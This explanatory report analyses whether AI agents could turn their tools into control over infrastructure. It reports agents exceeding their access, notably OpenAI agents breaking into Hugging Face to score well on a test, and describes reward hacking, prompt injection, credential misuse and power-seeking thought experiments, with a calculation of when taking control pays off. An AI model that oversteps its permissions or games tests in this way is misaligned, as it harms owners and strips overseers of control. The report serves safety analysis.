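# Can an AI system turn useful tools into control over infrastructure? The concepts, the arguments and the evidence

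## The question and the four claims behind it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Companies give agents tools for useful work such as writing software or maintaining servers. One worry in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, is that a capable agent could use those tools to gain influence over infrastructure because that influence helps with some further goal. The agent might end up with control that people cannot take back. Security specialists use the term "threat model" for an account of how harm could occur. This threat model has several parts, and each needs its own argument and evidence.

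Suppose a company's billing program takes nine hours to run every night, and an engineer asks an agent to bring that under one hour by Friday. The engineer, thinking only of the billing program, gives the agent access to the software repository, which holds the program's code and every earlier version of it, and to an account with a cloud provider, a business that rents out computers over the internet. The agent can read and change the code in the repository. It can also read anything else people left there, perhaps including a customer database password that someone pasted into a settings file and forgot. The cloud account lets it start new machines at the company's expense and, if the account has administrator rights, shut down machines that other teams depend on. If the company automatically sends new versions to its customers, the agent's changes to the code reach their computers too.

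### Agents, tools and permissions

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for some years. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter before choosing a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, ordinary software gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, for instance to run the billing program on last month's data, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished or the software stops the loop.

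A tool here is any program, service, credential or machine that an agent can act through. The set of tools can change during a task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents discover outside tools and data sources as well as use them. Some tools are also much broader than others. A tool that looks up exchange rates does one thing, whereas a tool that runs commands on a computer lets the agent do most of what the computer can do.

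Most services require a credential before they respond. A credential is anything that shows a user or program is allowed in, such as a password or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends with each request). An agent's permission is what its owners allow it to do, while its ability is everything that its credentials and software make possible. The billing agent has permission to speed up one program, but the forgotten password also gives it the ability to copy the customer database.

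Gaps of this kind are common and have ordinary causes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, points out that a fixed API key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds the key can use it. Such keys also tend to open a whole service when the job needs only a small part of it, and people leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. This is harder with agents, because people often use them for jobs whose steps nobody knows in advance. Booth and colleagues pose this to their readers as an open question. NIST warns that agents "can unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths to achieve their goals", and that even an agent with narrow access may find stray credentials and use them to get more. The warning draws on public comments and talks with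 people in the industry, so it reflects what security engineers expect and does not measure how often this happens.

A sandbox narrows an agent's ability by giving it an isolated environment where it can run code without reaching the systems outside. For the billing task, the sandbox might be a machine with a copy of the program, some made-up customer records and no connection to the real database, so the agent could not use the forgotten password to get in. But a sandbox protects outside systems only as well as it isolates the agent, and most useful sandboxes allow some outside connection because an agent that writes software usually needs to download other people's code.

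Another safeguard is to make the agent ask a person before each sensitive step. NIST expects this to become less effective quickly if agents ask too often, because people get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. People who supervise several agents at once also have less attention for each request. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for software and office work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

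*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, found that public models are improving rapidly at the kinds of work that go into AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. In October 2026 more than 40 million people a week were using Codex and its sister product ChatGPT for Work, according to *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

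### Two kinds of infrastructure

Digital infrastructure means the shared computing systems on which other software depends. It includes cloud services, networks, large computing clusters and package repositories, the public stores from which programmers download ready-made code. Physical infrastructure means the systems that deliver power and water and move goods and people. The two are connected because computers now operate many valves and circuit breakers, but access to digital infrastructure doesn't by itself give control of physical infrastructure. An agent with full access to a water company's cloud account might be able to read every customer's bill but have no way to reach the pumps.

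US law calls both kinds critical infrastructure. The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, the starting point for the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, applies the term to systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their loss would do debilitating damage to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The United States has sixteen official sectors, including energy, water, transportation and communications, according to *Critical Infrastructure*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE.

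This definition is good for deciding what to protect, but it fits the threat model imperfectly. It ranks systems by the damage their failure would cause, and an agent can cause that damage without gaining control. An agent that wrecks a power grid, for example, has no working grid left to control. The definition also leaves out much of the digital infrastructure that an agent could use. The billing company's cloud account is not vital to any nation, but it can supply computing power, money and a place to run more software.

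### Goals, power and scores

An agent's goal, as the term is used here, is the outcome that its behavior keeps tending towards when circumstances change, whether or not the agent has wishes or feelings. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, such as a parent's goal of keeping a child healthy. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues only because it helps with something else, such as the same parent's goal of saving money for the doctor's bill. If the billing agent rents a larger machine, getting the machine is presumably an instrumental goal. It is harder to tell from the outside which final goal the machine serves, because a larger machine would help with many of them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would generally share some instrumental ones, such as gaining resources.

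Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money is a familiar form, since the same sum can pay for a house or a lawsuit. Power over people is the narrower ability to decide outcomes against their will. For example, a water company could cut off a town until the residents accepted a higher price. An agent can gain a lot of general power, such as by collecting computing time, without gaining any power over people.

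Developers train and test agents by scoring their work, but the score never captures exactly what the developers want. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. If an agent uses somebody else's server because that is the shortest way to a high score, it can look like a bid for power even though the agent has no other use for the server.

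### The four claims

The threat model needs four claims, which come in this order:

1. Redirection: an AI agent can use tools for ends outside their designed function (what their makers built them to do) and outside the permission it has.
2. Motive: the agent's goals give it a reason to use tools in that way to gain influence over infrastructure.
3. Operational control: an agent that set out to do this could make the infrastructure do what serves its goal, which takes more than getting into the system.
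4. Lasting control: the agent could keep this up when the owners try to stop it, and could use its position to decide outcomes for people against their will.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose the billing agent uses the forgotten password to copy real customer records for a speed test, deletes the copy and finishes the job. That is redirection and a serious breach, but more influence over the company's systems would not have helped the agent. If an outsider tricks an agent into sending him files, that is also redirection, but the motive is the outsider's.

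An agent that schedules production in a factory would meet its targets more reliably if it controlled when the local substation supplied power, so it has a motive to seek that control. But it may be unable to operate the substation. The controls may be on a network with no link to the factory, or the agent may gain access but be unable to work out which breaker feeds which street.

An agent can also have operational control without lasting control. It might run a data center's cooling for an afternoon against the operators' wishes. The operators could then notice the rising temperatures, cancel the agent's credential, set the valves by hand and regain control by evening.

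The four claims follow the order of one particular route, and there are others. A city could choose to put an AI system in charge of its water network. The system would then have operational control from the first day without having redirected anything, and whether the city could later remove it would be a question only about lasting control. So even a good argument against redirection or motive does not rule out every way in which people might lose control of infrastructure.

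Readers can easily mistake support for one claim for support for all four, because the claims form a single story and its most vivid part tends to make the rest seem more plausible. For example, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to do well on an internal test. This is strong evidence of redirection. Using it as evidence of motive takes further argument, because a test score is a much smaller gain than influence over infrastructure, and it doesn't show whether any agent could run a power station. Abstract arguments, by contrast, can address motive without showing what agents are able to do. A proof that power would help with most goals would still be valid if no agent could operate a pump.

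Skeptics can also make the mistake of treating an argument against one claim as an argument against all four. If engineers show that they could retake a hijacked grid within a day, they have a good argument against lasting control. But they haven't refuted the other three claims, and a day without electricity can kill people.

Some arithmetic makes the relation between the claims clearer. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Say that someone gives redirection a probability of 0.9. Supposing redirection is true, they give motive 0.5. Supposing both are true, they give operational control 0.4, and supposing all three, they give lasting control 0.1. The probability that all four claims are true is then

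0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.018,

or a little under 2%. A person can therefore be nearly certain that agents will misuse their tools and still think the full threat model unlikely. The product of the first three numbers is 0.18, ten times as large. On these figures, most of the cases in which an agent could operate infrastructure are cases in which people could take it back.

These estimates also determine which evidence would change such a person's mind. Certainty about redirection would raise the total only from 0.018 to 0.02, so one more report of an agent misusing a password should hardly affect it. A finding that raised the estimate for lasting control from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the total.

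This kind of calculation goes wrong easily, usually by making the total too low. Each probability after the first should be estimated as if the earlier claims were true. An agent able to operate a power grid against its owners' wishes would be unusually capable, and so more likely than most to resist removal. Someone who forgets this and judges lasting control with today's ordinary agents in mind might put its probability at 0.03. The total would then be 0.0054, less than a third of the figure above. Almost any conclusion can also be made to look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Ten steps at 0.7 each multiply to less than 3%, even if a person who looked at the whole chain at once would have called it fairly likely.

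## What it means to repurpose a tool

Redirection happens when an agent uses a tool for something other than what people built it for. Policy makers call things that can serve both good and bad ends "dual use", but the term has two established meanings, and neither helps much with ordinary software.

### Two meanings of dual use

In export control, Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) counts goods, software and technology as dual-use if they have both civil and military uses. The definition also covers anything that can help to make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under this definition, a military use can be harmless, such as an army guarding a city with radar, and a harmful use can be civil, such as a burglar breaking into a house with a crowbar.

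Taken alone, the definition would cover nearly everything an army buys, including spreadsheet software. Other parts of the regulation determine which items need export authorization. One is a list of controlled items, and some of its entries are narrow. Coolant pumps, for example, are listed only if they are "specially designed or prepared" for a nuclear reactor's main cooling circuit. An item that is not on the list can still need authorization because of its intended use, for example when the authorities tell an exporter that it may go into chemical weapons or to a military user in a country under an arms embargo.

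The list does not cover most everyday software. A note in the regulation exempts programs that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help, and programs in the public domain. The US export agency, BIS, makes a similar exception for most destinations. The EU's mass-market exemption does not apply to information-security software such as encryption. The version of the list in force since November 20, 2026 covers some additional information-security libraries, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from a trade-software company.

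*Consent and its discontents* (2025), a paper on the health database UK Biobank, describes a "dual-use dilemma" in the life sciences, which arises when the same research could be used for good or harm. The usual example is the cheap manufacture of DNA, which helps scientists understand and treat viral diseases but could also help someone make a weapon.

Much of biology could conceivably help someone do harm, so US officials narrowed the term to "dual use research of concern". A 2024 policy put such research and work on enhanced pathogens under one review process. In May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House released the replacement, the *Stopping High Risk Life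 Sciences Research Policy* (2026), in July 2026. It targets "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and certain research abroad. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens towards judging what the research could lead to.

Some researchers now apply the life-science meaning to AI models trained on biological data, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) do in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. That meaning fits these models well because a single model can have a specific and very dangerous use. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026), a model that helps design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more harmful.

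The everyday tools of a software agent are different. A program that copies files will copy a family's photographs or a stolen database equally well. Nearly every program on the computer has both civil and military uses, and both good and bad ones, so calling the file copier dual use doesn't distinguish it from the others. Adding "of concern" doesn't help much either, because a file copier has no especially dangerous use by itself. The harm depends on whose files they are and where the copies go. Both sets of rules also apply when somebody has to make a decision, such as whether to allow a sale abroad or award a grant. The billing agent's tools are already installed, and nobody reviews anything when the agent starts to use one of them differently.

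Dual use is a property an item always has, while repurposing is something an agent does with it on a particular occasion, so describing repurposing takes different terms.

### Function, capacity and permission

Besides its designed function, a tool has a technical capacity, which is everything that someone could do with it. For example, the cloud provider designed the billing company's cloud account to rent out computers for customers' work, but the same computers could also send spam, store stolen files or mine cryptocurrency. The billing agent's permission is narrower than both the account's function and its capacity, because the engineer gave the agent access only to test one program.

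Repurposing a tool means using it for an end that is outside both its designed function and the permission given. An agent that keeps its notes in a spreadsheet because it has no text editor is using the spreadsheet for something it wasn't designed for, but nobody minds, and people value agents that can improvise. An agent that pays a genuine supplier's bill without waiting for the required approval goes outside its permission, but it uses the accounts program as designed. Its owners have reason to be annoyed, but they would call this overstepping rather than repurposing.

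Computer scientists also use "permission" in a narrower sense. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a classic tutorial on computer security, defines it as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to changing it. This report treats such a setting as part of technical capacity, because it determines what the computer will allow. Owners usually give permission for a particular purpose. A clinic may let an agent read patients' records to book appointments, but not to work out which patients are rich. The request to read a record is identical in both cases, so no file setting can distinguish them.

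Owners also leave a lot unsaid. The engineer who asked for a faster billing program mentioned neither the settings file nor the customer database. The engineer presumably expected the agent to read the settings file, but it would be strange to conclude that copying the database was also fine. In many real disputes about whether an agent exceeded its permission, people will have to ask what a reasonable employee would have taken the instruction to cover.

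### Four explanations of one event

Suppose the billing company's customer records turn up on a rented machine outside the company, and the logs show that the agent put them there. At least four explanations are possible.

An employee may have told the agent to copy the records because he planned to sell them, which is misuse by a person. The copying may instead have been an accident, in which the agent tried to copy made-up test records but a mistyped setting pointed it at the real ones. Or an outsider may have tricked the agent by hiding an instruction in downloaded code that told any AI system reading it to send the records to a certain address. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Finally, the agent may have redirected the tool on its own. Nobody told it to copy anything, but real records made for a more accurate speed test, so it used the forgotten password and copied them.

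The logs could look much the same whichever explanation is correct. Investigators can try to tell the explanations apart by changing one circumstance at a time and rerunning the task in a safe copy of the system. If the copying stops when they remove the employee's instruction, correct the setting or delete the hidden sentence, they have probably found the cause. If it continues after all three changes, the likely explanation is the agent's own way of pursuing the task. Agents don't behave identically on every run, so each test must be repeated many times. The causes can also combine. An employee who tells an agent to do "whatever it takes" contributes to what follows, even if they had no particular step in mind.

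Misuse and trickery are serious dangers, and it makes little difference to the customers why their records leaked. The cause matters for the threat model, though, because in both cases a person supplies the motive. When an agent repurposes a tool on its own, that is better evidence of what agents do unprompted, even if its goal is as modest as an accurate speed test. In a real case from 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package repository as a message board.

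### The confused deputy

Security engineers have known for decades that a computer can carry out a forbidden action without any part of it malfunctioning. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would put debugging notes, which help programmers find mistakes.

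Later the staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a license to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging notes. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it open the file, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

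Every part had followed its rules. Customers could name any output file, including one in another directory, which was useful. The compiler put the notes where the customer had asked. The operating system checked that the program making the request had the right to write there. The staff had a sound reason for granting the license. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging notes was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the license, although nobody had changed the code.

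Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the company. The compiler could not mark which one a request relied on, so it could use the company's authority while acting for the customer, which is the confusion the paper's title refers to. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin describe the same fault as too much "ambient authority", meaning rights that apply to everything a program does, no matter who asked for it.

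The obvious fixes all had problems. If the compiler rejected requests to write to the billing file, the other sensitive files in the directory would still be exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. If it rejected requests to write anywhere in the directory, it would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each added restriction broke programs that had worked before.

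Hardy's solution was to use capabilities in place of file names. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder has access to a certain object. The compiler would have one ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging notes. A customer with no ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

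Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees the same weakness in language models, and its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler's designers could have given it a way to keep its two sources of authority apart. A language model, however, receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. For this reason, the NCSC author quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented.

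Tickets therefore help less with an agent than they did with a compiler. The software around the model can keep a separate credential for each job, but if the model chooses which one to use, a hidden sentence can influence the choice. The NCSC advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC author's view that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad place to use a language model.

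Hardy doesn't mention why the customer named the billing file, but the notes would have overwritten the bills whether the motive was malice or curiosity. An agent can exploit the same kind of gap with no outsider involved. If it tries one route after another to finish a task, it may reach a forbidden result because it passes every check along the way. Such an agent isn't confused about whose authority it is using, and separating the authority of two masters wouldn't stop it if it already has the permission it needs.

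### Least privilege and its price

The direct reply to this is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out thirteen years before Hardy's article. If the staff at Tymshare had followed it, they would have let the compiler write to the statistics file and nothing else in the directory, and the billing records would have been safe. A customer could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it, so least privilege would have greatly limited the damage but left the compiler just as confused.

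Computers don't always let an administrator give a program only the rights it needs. Course notes from the University of Pisa give an example from the Unix operating system. A web server needs a special right to accept connections on port 80, the standard network port for web traffic. In traditional Unix, the administrator can grant this right only by running the server as the "root" user, which also gives it the right to erase every file on the machine.

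Narrow rights also make an agent less useful. Suppose the billing company takes away the agent's right to rent machines. The agent can still edit the code, but it can't find out whether the program now finishes within an hour on a full month's data, so the engineer has to run every test and report back. If the company also forbids downloads, the agent can't use an existing database library that is faster. Each right the company withholds means the agent has to ask a person about another step, so NIST's warning about people who click "allow" out of habit applies here. A company with a close deadline will be tempted to grant more rights than the job needs.

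Rights that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records can answer questions about bills, and an agent that can send email can write to suppliers, but an agent with both rights can email the customer list to anyone. A reviewer who checks rights one by one will miss this, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty rights make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and although most of these are harmless, someone has to find the ones that aren't.

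Some combinations depend on systems that the agent never accesses, such as the automatic updates that carry the billing agent's changes to customers. Splitting rights between two agents doesn't solve the problem if they can message each other, because the agent that can read the records can pass them to the agent that can send email.

Least privilege brings an agent's technical capacity closer to its permission, but it can't make the two match exactly. The clinic's agent needs to read patients' records to book appointments, and the same access lets it read them for other purposes.

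### Two cases from before today's agents

Two historical episodes test the definition. People chose the goals in both, so neither is evidence about the goals of AI systems.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had built a program that invents molecules that might work as medicines. The program's scoring rule rewarded molecules that were likely to act on a disease and penalized those likely to be toxic. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a talk on how such technology could be misused. The company's scientists had never considered the question. For the talk, they changed the rule to reward toxicity as well.

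Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two other scientists published the result in 2022. The program took less than six hours to produce 40,000 molecules that scored above the chosen threshold, according to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which reproduce much of the paper. The molecules included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic. The underlying software was similar to programs that anyone could download.

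How dangerous this was is open to dispute. The toxicities were a model's predictions, and designing a molecule is far from making a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough of them. That is a fair objection to the more alarming headlines, but it does not affect the narrower finding that a small change to the scoring rule turned a search for medicines into a search for poisons.

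King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) announced the paper, but the experiment wasn't repurposing by the definition above. The scientists demonstrated a technical capacity with full permission. The end was far outside the program's designed function, but the company was using its own program as it had chosen to, and the Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before the scientists submitted it. If an employee had run the same search in secret, that would have been misuse by a person. The case also shows why some capacities are hard to remove. A program that steers away from toxic molecules needs some way of recognizing them, so the capacity for harm came with the safety feature.

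The other episode involves intruders in computer networks. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024), with other US agencies and partners in four other countries, published guidance on "living off the land". NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) explains that intruders who do this use tools already present on a system and bring in no malicious code of their own. A fact sheet from the FBI describes how Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, stays in networks this way.

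The group had entered the office networks of American organizations, mostly in communications, energy, transportation and water, according to the advisory quoted in SoS-VO's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* reports signs that the group had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

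The method works because software for managing a network has to be able to run commands on all its machines, including the sensitive ones. An intruder who gains control of that software has the same reach, and the traces look like an administrator at work. CISA's own test teams, which break into networks to find their weaknesses, often use such methods, and defenders rarely notice them. CISA recommends keeping detailed logs and a record of normal activity, so that unusual activity shows up, but concedes that there is no foolproof solution.

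No owner had agreed to any of this, so the use was plainly outside permission. It is harder to say whether it was outside the tools' designed function, because the intruders used the software to run commands on distant machines, which is what the makers built it to do. It makes more sense to take "function" as the purpose the makers had in mind, which was to help owners run their networks. Living off the land then counts as repurposing, and so does the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which intruders opened circuit breakers with the operators' own controls. Neither would count if "function" meant the operation a tool performs.

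A drawback of this reading is that logs record operations, so investigators usually have to infer the end those operations serve. US agencies inferred that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. Someone would have to make a similar inference about what an AI agent's behavior tends towards, and that inference is already part of the claim about motive.

The claim about redirection is much easier to establish. Any tool general enough to be useful can do more than its makers intended, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that an agent can exploit this. Learning how often agents do so takes much more evidence. Suppose that each week 40 million people each give an agent ten tasks, and one task in a million ends in repurposing. These illustrative figures would produce 400 cases a week, more than enough for a steady supply of news stories, even though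 agents would almost never repurpose a tool.

A case of redirection also doesn't show how much influence an agent would seek. Volt Typhoon's plans, as US agencies understand them, required access that lasted for years, but the billing agent has a use for the customer records only until the program runs in under an hour.

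## The argument that most goals give a reason to seek power

The classic argument about motive is that some things help with almost any goal. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help the billing agent speed up its program, and they would also help an agent that has to cure a disease. If that is right, people can predict some of what a capable agent will seek without knowing its final goal. Influence over infrastructure is plausibly one of these things, since it can supply computing power and make an agent harder to switch off, so the billing agent could have a reason to seek it despite having no obvious use for a power station.

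### From a chess robot to six premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot built to play chess.

Even a harmless-sounding goal like playing chess gives the robot a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play once it is off. More computers would improve its play, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from other people. It also has a reason to improve its own software, because an improvement made today helps in every later game. Omohundro expected such a robot to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He doubted that barriers would help for long, since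 a system with a reason to get past a barrier would treat it as a problem to solve. For example, if its designers forbade it to change its own code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden work.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this into a thesis about instrumental convergence. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make agents with many different final goals more likely to achieve those goals in many kinds of situation. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. He also proposes that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. Together, the two theses imply that a very intelligent system with a trivial or harmful goal might still seek the same resources as one with a noble goal.

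Two thought experiments have helped make the idea vivid. In one, people ask an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone in the process. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, tentatively traces the story to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Bostrom used a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

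The other comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a future system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given tumors to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Russell's system needs power over people, because it has to overrule every patient on Earth, whereas Minsky's machine needs matter and people die because they are in the way.

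The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the worry as an explicit argument in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and restated it in 2025. It has six premises about what will be true by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that plan and act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. (A system is misaligned, roughly, if its goals are not the ones people want it to have.)
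4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, which avoids the most common mistake in multiplying probabilities. His 2021 version gave more than a trillion dollars of damage as a guide to what "high-impact" means. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies already sell agents to tens of millions of people and compete to make them more capable, even if those agents fall short of what Carlsmith had in mind.

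Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. If power helps with many goals, misaligned agents have a reason to seek it. It is also hard to find a goal useful to people that power would not help achieve, so designers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing goals carefully.

### Three strengths of the thesis

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people use one name for claims of very different strength. The weakest, which he calls Goal Realization, is that several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if the agents succeeded, humanity would permanently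 lose its power.

In his definition, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Other writers state only the weakest claim and call it instrumental convergence. Thorstad cites as examples Leonard Dung, who defends a version of the argument about near-term AI, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whose version draws on how developers train current systems.

Goal Realization is hard to deny. It covers only a "wide range" of goals, so it allows for exceptions such as an agent whose final goal is to be switched off.

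The inference to Goal Pursuit is weaker, because Goal Realization is about goals taken one at a time and agents usually have several. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he might occasionally compromise on these values, but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain.

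This shows that Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization alone. It doesn't show that AI agents have anything like Thorstad's scruples, which depends on how people build and train them. The analogy is also compatible with a mild form of Goal Pursuit. Thorstad says he does pursue money, by working for a monthly salary. An agent could likewise pursue computing power by asking its owners for a larger machine, which few people would consider a threat.

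The second claim, about motive, therefore falls between Thorstad's second and third strengths. An agent that asks for a larger machine satisfies Goal Pursuit, but its request wouldn't worry a security engineer. An agent that takes over a cloud provider's machines without permission has a worrying motive, even though it may gain nothing from disempowering humanity. So someone who rejects Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, as Thorstad does, could still accept that agents will sometimes have a reason to take control of infrastructure that isn't theirs.

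The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a matter of degree. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. The philosopher Gallow, who uses decision theory to test what agents with randomly chosen desires would do, gives a reason not to seek that much power that doesn't depend on scruples. As Thorstad reports, Gallow finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open, but he argues that disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to trade with.

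### When taking control pays

Even an agent with no scruples has to weigh what it would gain from extra control against what it would risk by seeking it. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose an agent's only concern is to finish one task. Without help, it succeeds with a chance of 0.90. With control of some extra machines, the chance would be 0.99. If it tries to take the machines and fails, its owners shut it down and the chance falls to 0. Call the chance that the attempt succeeds *q*. The agent gains by trying only if

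0.99 × *q* > 0.90, which means *q* > 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91.

Extra control would help this agent, as Goal Realization implies. But the agent is better off leaving the machines alone unless it is more than 91% sure of gaining control of them.

Suppose the task is much harder, and the agent's chance without help is only 0.10. The condition becomes *q* > 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10, so an attempt that would probably fail is now worth making. If the agent can't do the task at all by permitted means, the threshold is zero and any chance of success is enough. The agent has the same goal and the same lack of scruples in all these cases, and the threshold falls only because its owners gave it a harder task.

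The price of failure matters as much. Go back to the easier task and suppose that a failed attempt only sets the agent back, leaving it with a chance of 0.80 instead of 0. The threshold falls from 0.91 to

(0.90 − 0.80) / (0.99 − 0.80), or about 0.53.

If failure has no consequences, any chance of success is again enough reason to try. Many small attempts by software agents have almost no consequences if they fail. A password that doesn't work usually produces an error message, and the agent carries on with its task. But if an agent tried to take over a power station, the operators would probably notice and respond. An agent therefore has a considerably stronger motive to seek access when failure would do it little harm, and it is much easier to show that an agent has a motive to try a credential it comes across than to show that it has a motive to seize a power grid.

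Other values work in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent also cares about not taking what belongs to others, so that doing so subtracts *c* from the value it places on the outcome, on a scale where finishing the task is worth 1. If failure again means a shutdown, the agent now gains by trying only if 0.99 × *q* − *c* is greater than its chance without help. With the easy task, a *c* of 0.09 is enough to stop it even when it is certain to get the machines. The hard task requires a *c* of 0.89, about ten times as much. An agent whose modest concern for others stopped it from taking the machines in a thousand easy tasks might therefore try to take them in a hard one, with no change in its values. Testers who give agents only tasks they can finish without help would miss this.

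A side-constraint is a rule that forbids an action no matter how much it would help. Such a rule would stop the agent in both cases, if the agent recognizes that the rule covers the action. For example, a rule against theft may not stop an agent from taking an idle machine that it considers a spare.

A motive to take some control also doesn't grow by itself into a motive to take all of it. An agent with a 99% chance of achieving its goal can gain at most one more percentage point, so if a failed attempt would again mean a shutdown, it would have to be more than 99% sure of success before trying for more control. The billing agent has even less reason to try, because it has nothing more to gain once the program runs in under an hour. Open-ended goals don't have this limit. Russell's example depends on the words "as quickly as possible", because an agent with that goal always has some use for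 more laboratories or more patients.

One worked example can't show how often agents are in the dangerous position, where the task is hard and the agent loses little by making the attempt. Researchers have tried to get a more general answer from mathematical results known as power-seeking theorems.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does and does not show

Something like Minsky's thought experiment has now been tried. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

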